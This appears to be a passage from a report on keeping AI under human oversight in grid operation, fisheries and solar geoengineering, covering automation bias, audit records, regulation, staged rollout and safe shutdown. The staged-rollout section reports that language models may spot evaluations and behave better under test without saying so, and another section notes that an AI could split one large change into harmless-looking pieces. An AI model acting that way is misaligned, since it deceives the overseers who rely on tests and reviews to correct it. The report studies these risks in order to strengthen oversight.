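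- In real time, the tool flags a violation. The operator asks for options in one region within five minutes and picks one.
- Later the same day, the operator fixes part of a plan and has the tool work out the rest. The tool keeps testing the plan against new forecasts and gives a warning if it stops being good enough.
- For the next day, the operator compares several forecasts and looks for a plan that works in more than one.

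This design goes further than GridOptions does now, but the operator still chooses the plan and starts the switching. Experts commented on a mock-up, and nobody measured decisions in live operation. The design is therefore a sensible next step for an advisory tool, but it does not support letting such a tool act alone.

The thesis also describes how a TenneT operator's authority changes with the state of the grid. In the normal state, operators don't force changes on producers. In the alert state, they ask producers to reduce output and can pay those who refuse. In an emergency, they may give orders without consent. If an AI system inherited the operator's permissions, it would gain the most power in the conditions it had seen least. Designers should set its permissions separately for each state, and an emergency should not widen them unless somebody has approved that in advance.

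### How well people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because no alarm went off. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task. Students who had only their instruments responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with only 59% for students who also had a computer aid that did not alert them to the event, although the instruments still showed it.

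Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a control room, approving a plan may take one click while rejecting it means working out another. A designer can make rejecting a plan easier by having a tested alternative ready.

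These participants had little at stake, so their results probably exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a task from their own job, and these include all four that found none. (The survey's subgroups add up to ten studies, so its counts are slightly off.) Grid operators are experts doing their own job, so they may well do better than the students. This is an inference, because direct experiments on grid operators are lacking. An operator who sees an AI error once a month also has less practice at finding them than a participant who sees ten in an hour.

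An AI's explanations are a weaker safeguard than they seem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Adding explanations made the team no more accurate than it was when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A fluent explanation from a language model could easily have the same effect on an operator.

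Koster's thesis cites work by Cao, Gomez and Huang, who found that people rely more on AI suggestions, and override them less, when they have little time to look for themselves. People can also override too much. In other research the thesis cites, a single AI error reduced trust more than a single success restored it. An operator who has just seen a bad plan may therefore reject several good ones.

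Skill loss is harder to measure, because it takes months and affects the work people do without the tool. The best-known figures come from a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy (Budzyń et al., 2025). In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. A grid company can reduce the risk of skill loss by having operators regularly run a simulated shift without AI. New operators need this practice most, because they may never have learned to plan without it.

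### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 requests a month and five are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5% of the time. That record will look excellent, even though the approval step stops none of the errors. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame for a failure without having had real control.

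A high approval rate can mean that the AI's plans are good or that nobody is checking them. One way to find out is to plant known errors, as airport security does by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. If a grid company plants 50 faulty plans and reviewers catch 40, it can estimate that they catch about 80% of such errors, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. The planted plans should imitate real faults, such as a study that leaves out a planned outage, and the limit layer must keep any that reviewers approve from reaching equipment.

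The test should also count how often reviewers reject good plans, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for tests of people who work with AI. A reviewer who catches four of the five errors but rejects 10% of the good plans will reject about 104 plans a month, only four of which contain errors. Each needless rejection wastes time or money, and colleagues may soon ignore the reviewer.

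Showing alternatives, as GridOptions does, makes a reviewer compare plans instead of just approving the only one offered. This works best when the alternatives differ in ways that matter. If an AI offers one good plan and two obviously bad ones, the reviewer has no more choice than with a single plan. At least one option should therefore come from a different method, such as the operator's usual procedure.

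Reviewers should also record a reason before they read the AI's advice, because afterwards they can copy its reasoning. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think before using the AI's advice, for example by deciding first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked those designs least. A company could use the method only for irreversible decisions and accept that reviewers may dislike it.

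The last remedy is to limit the number of requests. If reviewers have two hours in a shift for approvals and a proper check takes six minutes, they can handle 20. If the system sends 60, they must either spend two minutes on each or approve 40 without checking them. The California ISO's staff face a similar problem with hundreds of outage requests a day. When there are too many requests, the company can add reviewers, move low-risk actions into the group that the AI may take within limits, or have the system do less. It should also treat related actions as one request and assess their combined effect, because an AI could otherwise split one large change into many small ones that each look harmless.

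### Keeping records

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the AI received, what it proposed and what people did with the proposal. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's judgement that most utilities could not work this out afterwards. A utility could easily check whether this is true of its own records by picking ten AI decisions from last month at random and trying to reproduce them.

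A useful record contains:

- the measurements and forecasts the AI received, with their times
- the version of the model and its settings
- every option it produced, including those it ranked low
- the result of each check by the limit layer
- who approved or rejected the action, when, and for what reason
- what happened on the grid afterwards

Storage is not an obstacle. At 5 megabytes per decision, a controller that acts every five minutes would produce about half a terabyte of records a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

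Recording why the AI chose an action is harder, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Investigators will learn more by rerunning the decision with one input changed. If the AI cited a particular reading as its reason, and the plan stays the same without that reading, the reason was probably wrong. Investigators can run this test only if the company still has the version of the model that made the decision. An outside supplier may withdraw that version, so the contract should guarantee access to it. The company should also keep the record where the AI can't edit it.

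### What regulators require

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water companies to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common frameworks for governing AI. The commission's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so a utility must list a tool even if a person makes the final decision. The order does not itself determine which actions need human approval.

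The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for most of the continent's high-voltage grid. One standard requires grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. A program can't hold one, so it can't formally replace the certified operator. But the standard doesn't specify how much of the operator's work a program may prepare, or whether clicking "approve" on a list of 60 actions counts as operating the grid. A company could therefore comply even if its operators approved the program's actions as a formality.

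The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running electricity supply or certain other infrastructure. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The system must also keep logs automatically. Picault and Goubet assume that AI in grid studies will need human oversight under the Act.

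Those duties are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act with European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the change took effect on 27 July and did not suspend duties that already applied. The dates in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, give this position for early December 2026:

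| Part of the Act | In force? |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Yes, since February 2025, with additions since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, including human oversight and logs | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | No, from 2 August 2028 |

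Even in 2027, some grid tools may fall outside the rules. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the installation or people's health and safety. That probably covers an AI that decides when to disconnect equipment, but it might not cover a planning tool such as GridOptions, even though a bad plan could also cause a blackout.

The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, calls this recognition of human fallibility vague. The criticism is fair, because a supplier might meet the duty with a warning on the screen, and a person who knows about the bias can still have it. Technical standards could require more, such as measuring the share of errors that overseers catch, but by October 2026 European standards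 bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. For now, grid companies that want effective oversight will have to set their own tests.

### Who may decide about geoengineering

The effects of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) may be permanent, and people have time to judge it, so a named body should approve each step. No body has the agreed authority to do so, whereas a power grid has an operator and a fishery has ministers or a council. Governments have proposed two resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, but the assembly adopted neither, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026).

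Researchers have tried to find out how governments would negotiate over this. *Who decides?* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes three two-day crisis simulations led by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and colleagues. They were part of a project funded by ARIA and led by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The 35 participants, who included academics, policy experts and people from civil society, played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines.

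None of the three groups agreed on a way to govern SAI. Rivalry and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern about the climate. Players often overlooked the scientists, especially early on, and false claims went unchallenged. Those who played states protected their own experiments by exploiting the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves were at a disadvantage throughout.

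BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference session on the method, describes the exercises' purpose as studying decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". That makes the players' failure to agree less surprising, and three runs are too few to estimate the odds of a real agreement. The way the talks failed is more informative, because the players ignored the scientists without being told to.

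The same project produced four scenarios set in 2036, with input from more than 250 people. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) concludes from them that politics may drive decisions on SAI more than climate science does. It also finds that independent monitoring of the atmosphere would be useful to every country, whatever its position on SAI. In one scenario, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and no one can verify the accusation.

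There are three main positions on who should be allowed to do what:

- Supporters of research argue that governments will face the decision anyway and need independent evidence. Trish Lavery, who led the scenario work, points out that even a country opposed to geoengineering might want to know what it means "if it's done to you".
- Supporters of a non-use agreement want governments to rule out deployment and stop preparing for it. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes exploring such techniques as a climate policy option at all. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports on researchers who find that international law points the same way.
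- Supporters of state control would leave the decision to national governments, alone or in small groups. Governments answer to their citizens and could keep private companies out. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the climate, so governments may be the only serious candidates in any case.

The exercises raise concerns for each side. States used "research" as cover, as campaigners for non-use fear. But a non-use agreement would depend on detecting violations, which takes the kind of monitoring and expertise that research programmes build. State control fares worst, because a government answers only to its own citizens while the effects cross every border. In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young argue that researchers can't leave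 out conflict over the technology, because international politics is becoming more aggressive.

No one can yet claim public approval for solar geoengineering either. Participants in a British public dialogue, Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026), began with very little awareness of the idea and focused on its risks. Those less convinced of climate change were more likely to have heard of solar geoengineering.

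### Advising parties who disagree about the goal

An AI adviser can't solve this by calculating the best outcome, because the parties disagree about what counts as best. In an invented example, three countries each estimate their own losses:

| Option | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 2 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Moderate injection | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Full injection | 6 | 2 | 9 | 17 |

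A program that minimises the total will recommend moderate injection, which leaves two of the three countries worse off than no injection would. If country C has four times the population of each of the others and the program weights losses by population, the totals become 31, 32 and 44, and the program will recommend no injection. The science is the same in both cases, so the recommendation depends on the weights, which the program's designer probably chose without asking the countries.

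The adviser should therefore show the whole table and how the ranking changes with the weights. It can also look for deals between countries. Country B gains 4 from moderate injection while A and C lose 1 each, so if these amounts are in money, B could compensate both and still be better off. A and C may refuse, for instance because they object to anyone controlling the climate, whatever the compensation. The adviser should report that objection as stated rather than count it as a loss of 1.

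The adviser should also give every party the same facts. All of them should be able to run the model, change its assumptions and see who paid for it, and those without their own scientists need money to hire some. Otherwise a better AI would widen the disadvantage seen in ARIA's exercises. When one party makes a false claim about the science, the adviser should correct it for everyone, even if the claim helps the government that pays for the system. A government may keep its negotiating strategy private, but any private advice it gets should be based on the same climate results that the others receive.

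Non-use should be an option in the table, with its drawbacks and benefits worked out as carefully as those of the other options. If the adviser treats it only as the baseline, the parties will see many versions of injection and only one of refusal, which makes refusal look like the lack of a plan. A non-use option could include faster emissions cuts, help for the hottest countries and a monitoring system.

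Even good advice may have little influence, since players in the exercises often ignored the scientists in the room. If talks end without agreement, an AI adviser should report that, rather than present a compromise nobody has accepted as the result. No body has agreed authority to set a target temperature, so nobody can legitimately give one to an AI controller. Until one does, AI for stratospheric aerosol injection should only advise, with no connection to aircraft.

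## Starting in stages, monitoring and stopping safely

People should extend an AI system's role gradually, even if it only gives advice. The usual order is simulation, shadow running, a small reversible trial, and then wider use. In shadow running, the system works on live data and records what it would do, while people still make the decisions.

Before each stage, designers should write down which results would allow them to go on and which would mean going back, and someone outside the team should authorise the move. The table gives example criteria, with invented thresholds, for a program that sets voltages every five minutes, like the one in Jiangsu.

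| Stage | Go on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, including runs that start in dangerous states | The limit layer stops every dangerous command in 30,000 runs | It misses one |
| Shadow running for three months | Engineers find no dangerous proposal that the limit layer would have passed | They find one, or the program often fails to answer in time |
| Trial in one zone for four months | Line losses fall by more than two standard errors | A plant trips because of a command, or the limit layer blocks more than one command a day |
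| Wider use, one zone at a time | Each new zone repeats the trial's result | The supplier changes the model, or engineers rebuild part of the grid |

An AI that makes a proposal every five minutes will make about 26,000 in three months of shadow running. If none is dangerous, engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous proposals is below about one in 8,600, or 12 a year. The real assurance is weaker because consecutive proposals are made under nearly the same conditions.

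Shadow running also can't show what the program's own actions would have done. When the program and the operator disagree, only the operator's choice reaches the grid, so engineers have to simulate the program's. They should examine each disagreement instead of counting agreements, since a program that copied the operators, mistakes included, would always agree with them. Operators should not see the program's proposals at this stage, because they might start following them.

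Managers set a fishery's quota only once a year, so ten years of shadow running would yield ten decisions. They can replay past seasons instead, as long as the program receives only the data that existed at the time.

A language model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested than in real use, so simulated tests of one may mislead. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the UK institute's earlier tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about a language-model agent than about a controller that receives only meter readings.

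### The SAI Research Roadmap

Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, published in September 2026, applies the same approach to SAI itself. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, compares it to clinical trials, in which researchers learn what they can at one scale before moving to a larger one. The Roadmap contains 45 research activities in four phases:

| Phase | Main new work | Time | Cost | Estimated cut in uncertainty about cooling |
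|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory studies, existing observations | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No estimate |
| 1 | Small outdoor releases, to see how particles form and grow | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2 | Larger releases, to see how winds spread the particles | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
| 3 | Slow, monitored cooling | Ongoing | Not yet estimated | No estimate |

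Together, the first three phases would take 10–22 years and cost between $370 million and $1.36 billion. Gruener calls the lower figures minimums because they assume that coordinated funding starts soon and that work runs in parallel wherever possible.

The percentages show how much the range of estimates for cooling per tonne injected would narrow. Reflective's *Methodology* says current models put this cooling at 0.07 to 0.17 °C for each million tonnes a year, so cooling the planet by 1 °C could take 6 to 14 million tonnes a year. If the middle of the range stayed at 0.12 °C, narrowing the range by 25% would put the amount needed at 6 to 12 million tonnes a year, and narrowing it by 66% would put it at 7 to 10 million. The 66% is the total after Phase 2 and includes the 25%.

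Reflective obtained the 25% by multiplying two estimates. Differences in particle size account for about 40% of the variation between models, and the Phase 1 experiment might resolve about 60% of the uncertainty about size, which gives 24%. This may be too hopeful, because if "variation" means variance, as it often does in statistics, removing 24% of it would narrow the typical error by only about 13%. Also, the 60% comes from runs of a single climate model.

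For Phase 2, Reflective compared simulations that inject sulphur dioxide with simulations that dim the sun evenly. The models disagreed about two-thirds less when the sun was dimmed, because those simulations don't have to include the particles' behaviour. Reflective treats this as the largest reduction the experiment could achieve, since it assumes the experiment would settle every question about particle size, lifetime and spread. Both estimates measure disagreement between models, and models can agree more closely and still all be wrong.

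At each gate, independent reviewers would weigh the evidence against criteria set in advance. Gruener suggests they ask whether projections have become much more precise, whether any scenario would reduce climate risks, and whether the next phase could be run responsibly and would answer questions that still matter. If any answer is no, researchers repeat the work or the programme stops. The second question is essential because research could meet the first criterion by showing, with almost no uncertainty left, that SAI is harmful.

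The gates have two weaknesses. First, Reflective would not judge the gates itself, but the tests it proposes rely on its own database, which rates each open question by importance and uncertainty. Before Phase 2, for example, every high-priority uncertainty must fall to medium or lower. Reviewers should therefore make their own ratings. Second, Gruener describes gates before Phases 2 and 3 but none before Phase 1, which includes the first outdoor releases and so carries the political risk of setting a precedent.

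The Roadmap uses AI mainly for emulators, which would predict regional climate and effects such as crop yields. Reflective plans for the emulators to report how much the underlying models disagree. It also plans to validate them, but sets no standard they must meet. A volcanic eruption would be a good test. Researchers could record an emulator's forecast within days of the eruption and compare it with what happened. This is also the closest SAI can get to shadow running, because there are no human operators for the AI to run alongside. The Roadmap already includes preparations for measuring eruptions quickly.

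### Momentum towards use

Critics object that each stage of research makes deployment more likely, whatever the research finds. The Roadmap's engineering work could have this effect because it includes studies of new aircraft and sulphur supply chains, which a deployment would also need. By the end of Phase 2, companies and research teams would have contracts and jobs that depended on the work continuing.

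There are already signs of such pressure. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the October summit in Reykjavik, told Heatmap News that it is increasingly clear "we are screwed" on climate. Someone who believes this has a reason to see a failed gate as a delay too dangerous to accept. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, from a group that works on the governance of solar geoengineering, describes the momentum at the summit as "both promising and concerning" and reports that some people want the field to move faster, with fewer constraints.

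Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, takes the objection seriously but still sees value in tests. Nemet surveyed proposed SAI activities and found a gap of seven orders of magnitude between the largest experiments and plans for early deployment. Going straight from one to the other would mean discovering problems only once they affected everyone. Intermediate-sized tests could reveal them sooner. To guard against momentum, Nemet proposes exit ramps, which are conditions, set before a test, under which the programme must not continue.

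Exit ramps are a good reply if somebody can enforce them. But the gates, as Gruener describes them, would let researchers repeat a failed phase any number of times. Funders could allow only one repeat and refuse to pay for the next phase's aircraft until reviewers approve that phase. The research preserves option value only if a bad result can still end the programme. Even strict funders could not stop a government from using the published results to deploy on its own.

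### How long a trial takes to show an effect

The first physical test of SAI can be completely reversible. One British project funded by ARIA plans to test candidate materials inside a container, without releasing them. But a trial small enough to be harmless is too small to show how the climate would respond.

Suppose global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and a programme cools the planet by 0.1 °C. Researchers compare the average of n years before the programme with the average of n years after it starts. The standard error of the difference is

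0.1 × √(2/n)

For a cooling of 0.1 °C to equal two standard errors, n must be 8. The comparison therefore takes eight years before and eight years after, even if each year's variation is independent of the last. More generally,

years needed on each side = 8 × (yearly variation ÷ effect)²

A real trial would take longer. With eight years on each side, the measured cooling would fall below two standard errors half the time by chance, and an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold takes about 16 years on each side. Warm years also tend to follow warm years. If successive years have a correlation of 0.5, the trial would need about 23 years on each side instead of eight. Greenhouse gases might meanwhile warm the planet by 0.16 °C between the two eight-year periods, at 0.2 °C a decade, so researchers would have to estimate and subtract a warming larger than the cooling they were looking for.

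Phase 2 of the Roadmap would release roughly 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in a season. Repeating that every year would cool the planet by about 0.003 °C, and confirming the cooling would take nearly 9,000 years on each side of the comparison. Reflective's scientific advisers likewise said in a 2024 report that outdoor experiments would have no detectable effect on the surface climate. Phases 1 and 2 can therefore test how the particles behave, but only Phase 3 could directly test their effect on temperature and rainfall.

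By the same formula, a cooling of 0.3 °C would be detectable within a year or two once the planet had responded. But it would take about 2.5 million tonnes a year, a hundred times the Phase 2 release, which is hard to call a trial. Regional rainfall would still be uncertain. If a region's rainfall varies by 15% from year to year and SAI changes it by 5%, confirming the change takes 72 years of records before SAI begins and another 72 after. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* describes how politicians might abandon a programme in its first year or two after a weather disaster that people blamed on it. By then, the rainfall record alone could not show whether they were right to blame it.

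Grid companies can test much faster because they can switch a program on and off. If daily line losses vary by 10% and the program cuts them by 3.6%, about 62 days with it and 62 without are enough to detect the reduction. Engineers should choose the days at random, so that operators don't switch the program off whenever conditions look difficult. A test like this would have given the Xinchang pilot the comparison it lacked.

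Fisheries fall between power grids and solar geoengineering. If catches vary by 30% a year and a new rule raises them by 10%, a single lake would need 72 years under each rule to detect the difference. A province with 36 similar lakes could try the new rule in half of them and get the same amount of data in four years, as long as the lakes vary independently. Managers of an ocean stock such as northern cod have only one stock to test, so they have to rely more on simulation and cautious quota changes.

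### What a sudden stop would do

SAI masks warming but leaves the greenhouse gases in the air, so the warming returns if injection stops. The one-box climate model gives the speed. While a programme holds temperature steady, F − λT − u = 0. Masking 1 °C takes a cooling u of λ × 1, or 1.2 W m⁻². If that cooling suddenly disappears, the planet gains heat at the same rate:

C dT/dt = 1.2, so dT/dt = 1.2/8 = 0.15 °C a year

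The warming slows as the planet heats up and radiates more heat, but 0.78 °C has returned after ten years. This rapid warming is called termination shock. If operators instead reduce the cooling evenly over 50 years, the masked warming returns at no more than about 0.2 °C a decade. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) also arrive at 50 years per degree of cooling, by limiting warming to the fastest rate in an optimistic emissions scenario. Any further greenhouse warming adds to the warming that returns.

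Species might be unable to keep up if SAI stopped suddenly. The ecologist Christopher Trisos and colleagues simulated 50 years of SAI that began and ended abruptly. According to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, after the stop species would have to shift their ranges almost three times as fast as under warming without geoengineering to stay in a suitable climate. On land, they would typically have to move about 10 km a year, but animals have moved less than 2 km a year on average in response to recent warming. In the simulation, the rapid start also warmed the tropical Pacific in a way that could bring drought and fire to the Amazon. The team simulated an abrupt start and end to find the upper limit of the danger, and Trisos says the study does not show that every SAI scheme would harm wildlife.

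### Why a shock may be avoidable

Parker and Irvine argue that termination shock would occur only if the cooling were large, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. In full climate models, about half of the eventual warming occurs within a decade of a sudden change in forcing. Suddenly stopping a programme that masks only 0.4 °C could therefore add about 0.2 °C of warming over the following decade, the rate they take as the threshold for a shock.

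Operators of a larger programme would still have time to restart it, whereas a power cut does harm almost immediately. About 92% of the particles remain after a month, and more than half after eight months. With this decay included, the one-box model shows only 0.05 °C of warming returning in the first year if the programme had been masking 1 °C. That figure is too low, because the full models react faster at first. They show about a quarter of their eventual response within a year of a sudden change, compared with 14% in the one-box model. SRM360 cites a simulation in which a one-year interruption lost 20% of the cooling, which then recovered quickly.

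Backup aircraft in other countries could restart injection during those months. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme costs $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. On those figures, world output would have to fall by more than 90% before keeping the programme going cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. A nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could still force the programme to stop, and the shock from stopping would make that catastrophe worse.

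Politicians could also choose to stop, but if several countries can inject aerosols, a government that wants an immediate end has to prevent all the others from continuing. Parker and Irvine count this as protection against a sudden stop, but admit that it could trap poor countries in a programme that harms them.

Parker and Irvine's physical argument is convincing for a programme with spare equipment in several countries. Their political argument is weaker, because it assumes that governments would pay for backups and keep cooperating. They cite the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as failures to take precautions, and note that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. Basing aircraft in ten countries gives little protection if they all depend on the same AI system for instructions.

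### Switching off the AI without stopping the intervention

People should be able to switch off an AI system immediately if they lose confidence in it. But the aerosol injection, power supply or fishing limits it helped manage usually have to continue, so designers need to specify in advance how people will manage them without it.

If the AI is switched off, SAI crews should keep injecting the amounts that people last approved, at the approved latitudes, using a schedule stored outside the AI system. They should not repeat the AI's last recommendation, because it may be the reason for the shutdown. A fixed schedule can safely run for a year, since even under the very high emissions in the simulations by Kravitz and colleagues, the planet warmed by only about 0.06 °C a year without extra cooling. At the next annual review, scientists can calculate new amounts with a linear feedback formula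 and measurements from instruments the AI doesn't control. If governments want to end the programme, they should decide that separately from switching off the AI and phase it out gradually.

Grid dispatch can't stay fixed for even an hour because demand keeps changing. Governors on the power stations hold the frequency for the first seconds of a handover. Conventional software should already have a dispatch schedule that operators can send at once, updated every 5 to 15 minutes. Reserves have to cover any rise in demand during the handover. If demand is rising by 50 MW a minute and the handover takes ten minutes, the operator needs 500 MW on top of the reserve for losing a power station. If the data network has failed too, staff can phone the plants in the order given on a printed list. The limit layer and any verified backup controllers should stay on throughout.

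Fishery managers have more time, but keeping the old quota indefinitely could destroy a declining stock. The current quota and any closed areas should stay in force until the season ends, unless other evidence shows that the stock is in danger. Staff then apply the published harvest control rule by hand, using the latest survey. If they can't produce an estimate they trust, they could cut the quota by, say, 20% each year until they can, which would roughly halve it after three years. If the last reliable estimate was near the danger limit, the fishery should close. Stopping fishing is much safer than stopping SAI, because the fish benefit and the government can compensate the crews.

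People need to practise all of this while the AI is working. A grid company could switch it off for one quiet shift each month, chosen at random. Fisheries staff could calculate the quota by hand every year before looking at the AI's figure, and an SAI programme could make every fifth annual adjustment without it. These exercises would also show how much the AI improves the results. If people do nearly as well without it, managers may decide that the system isn't worth the risk.
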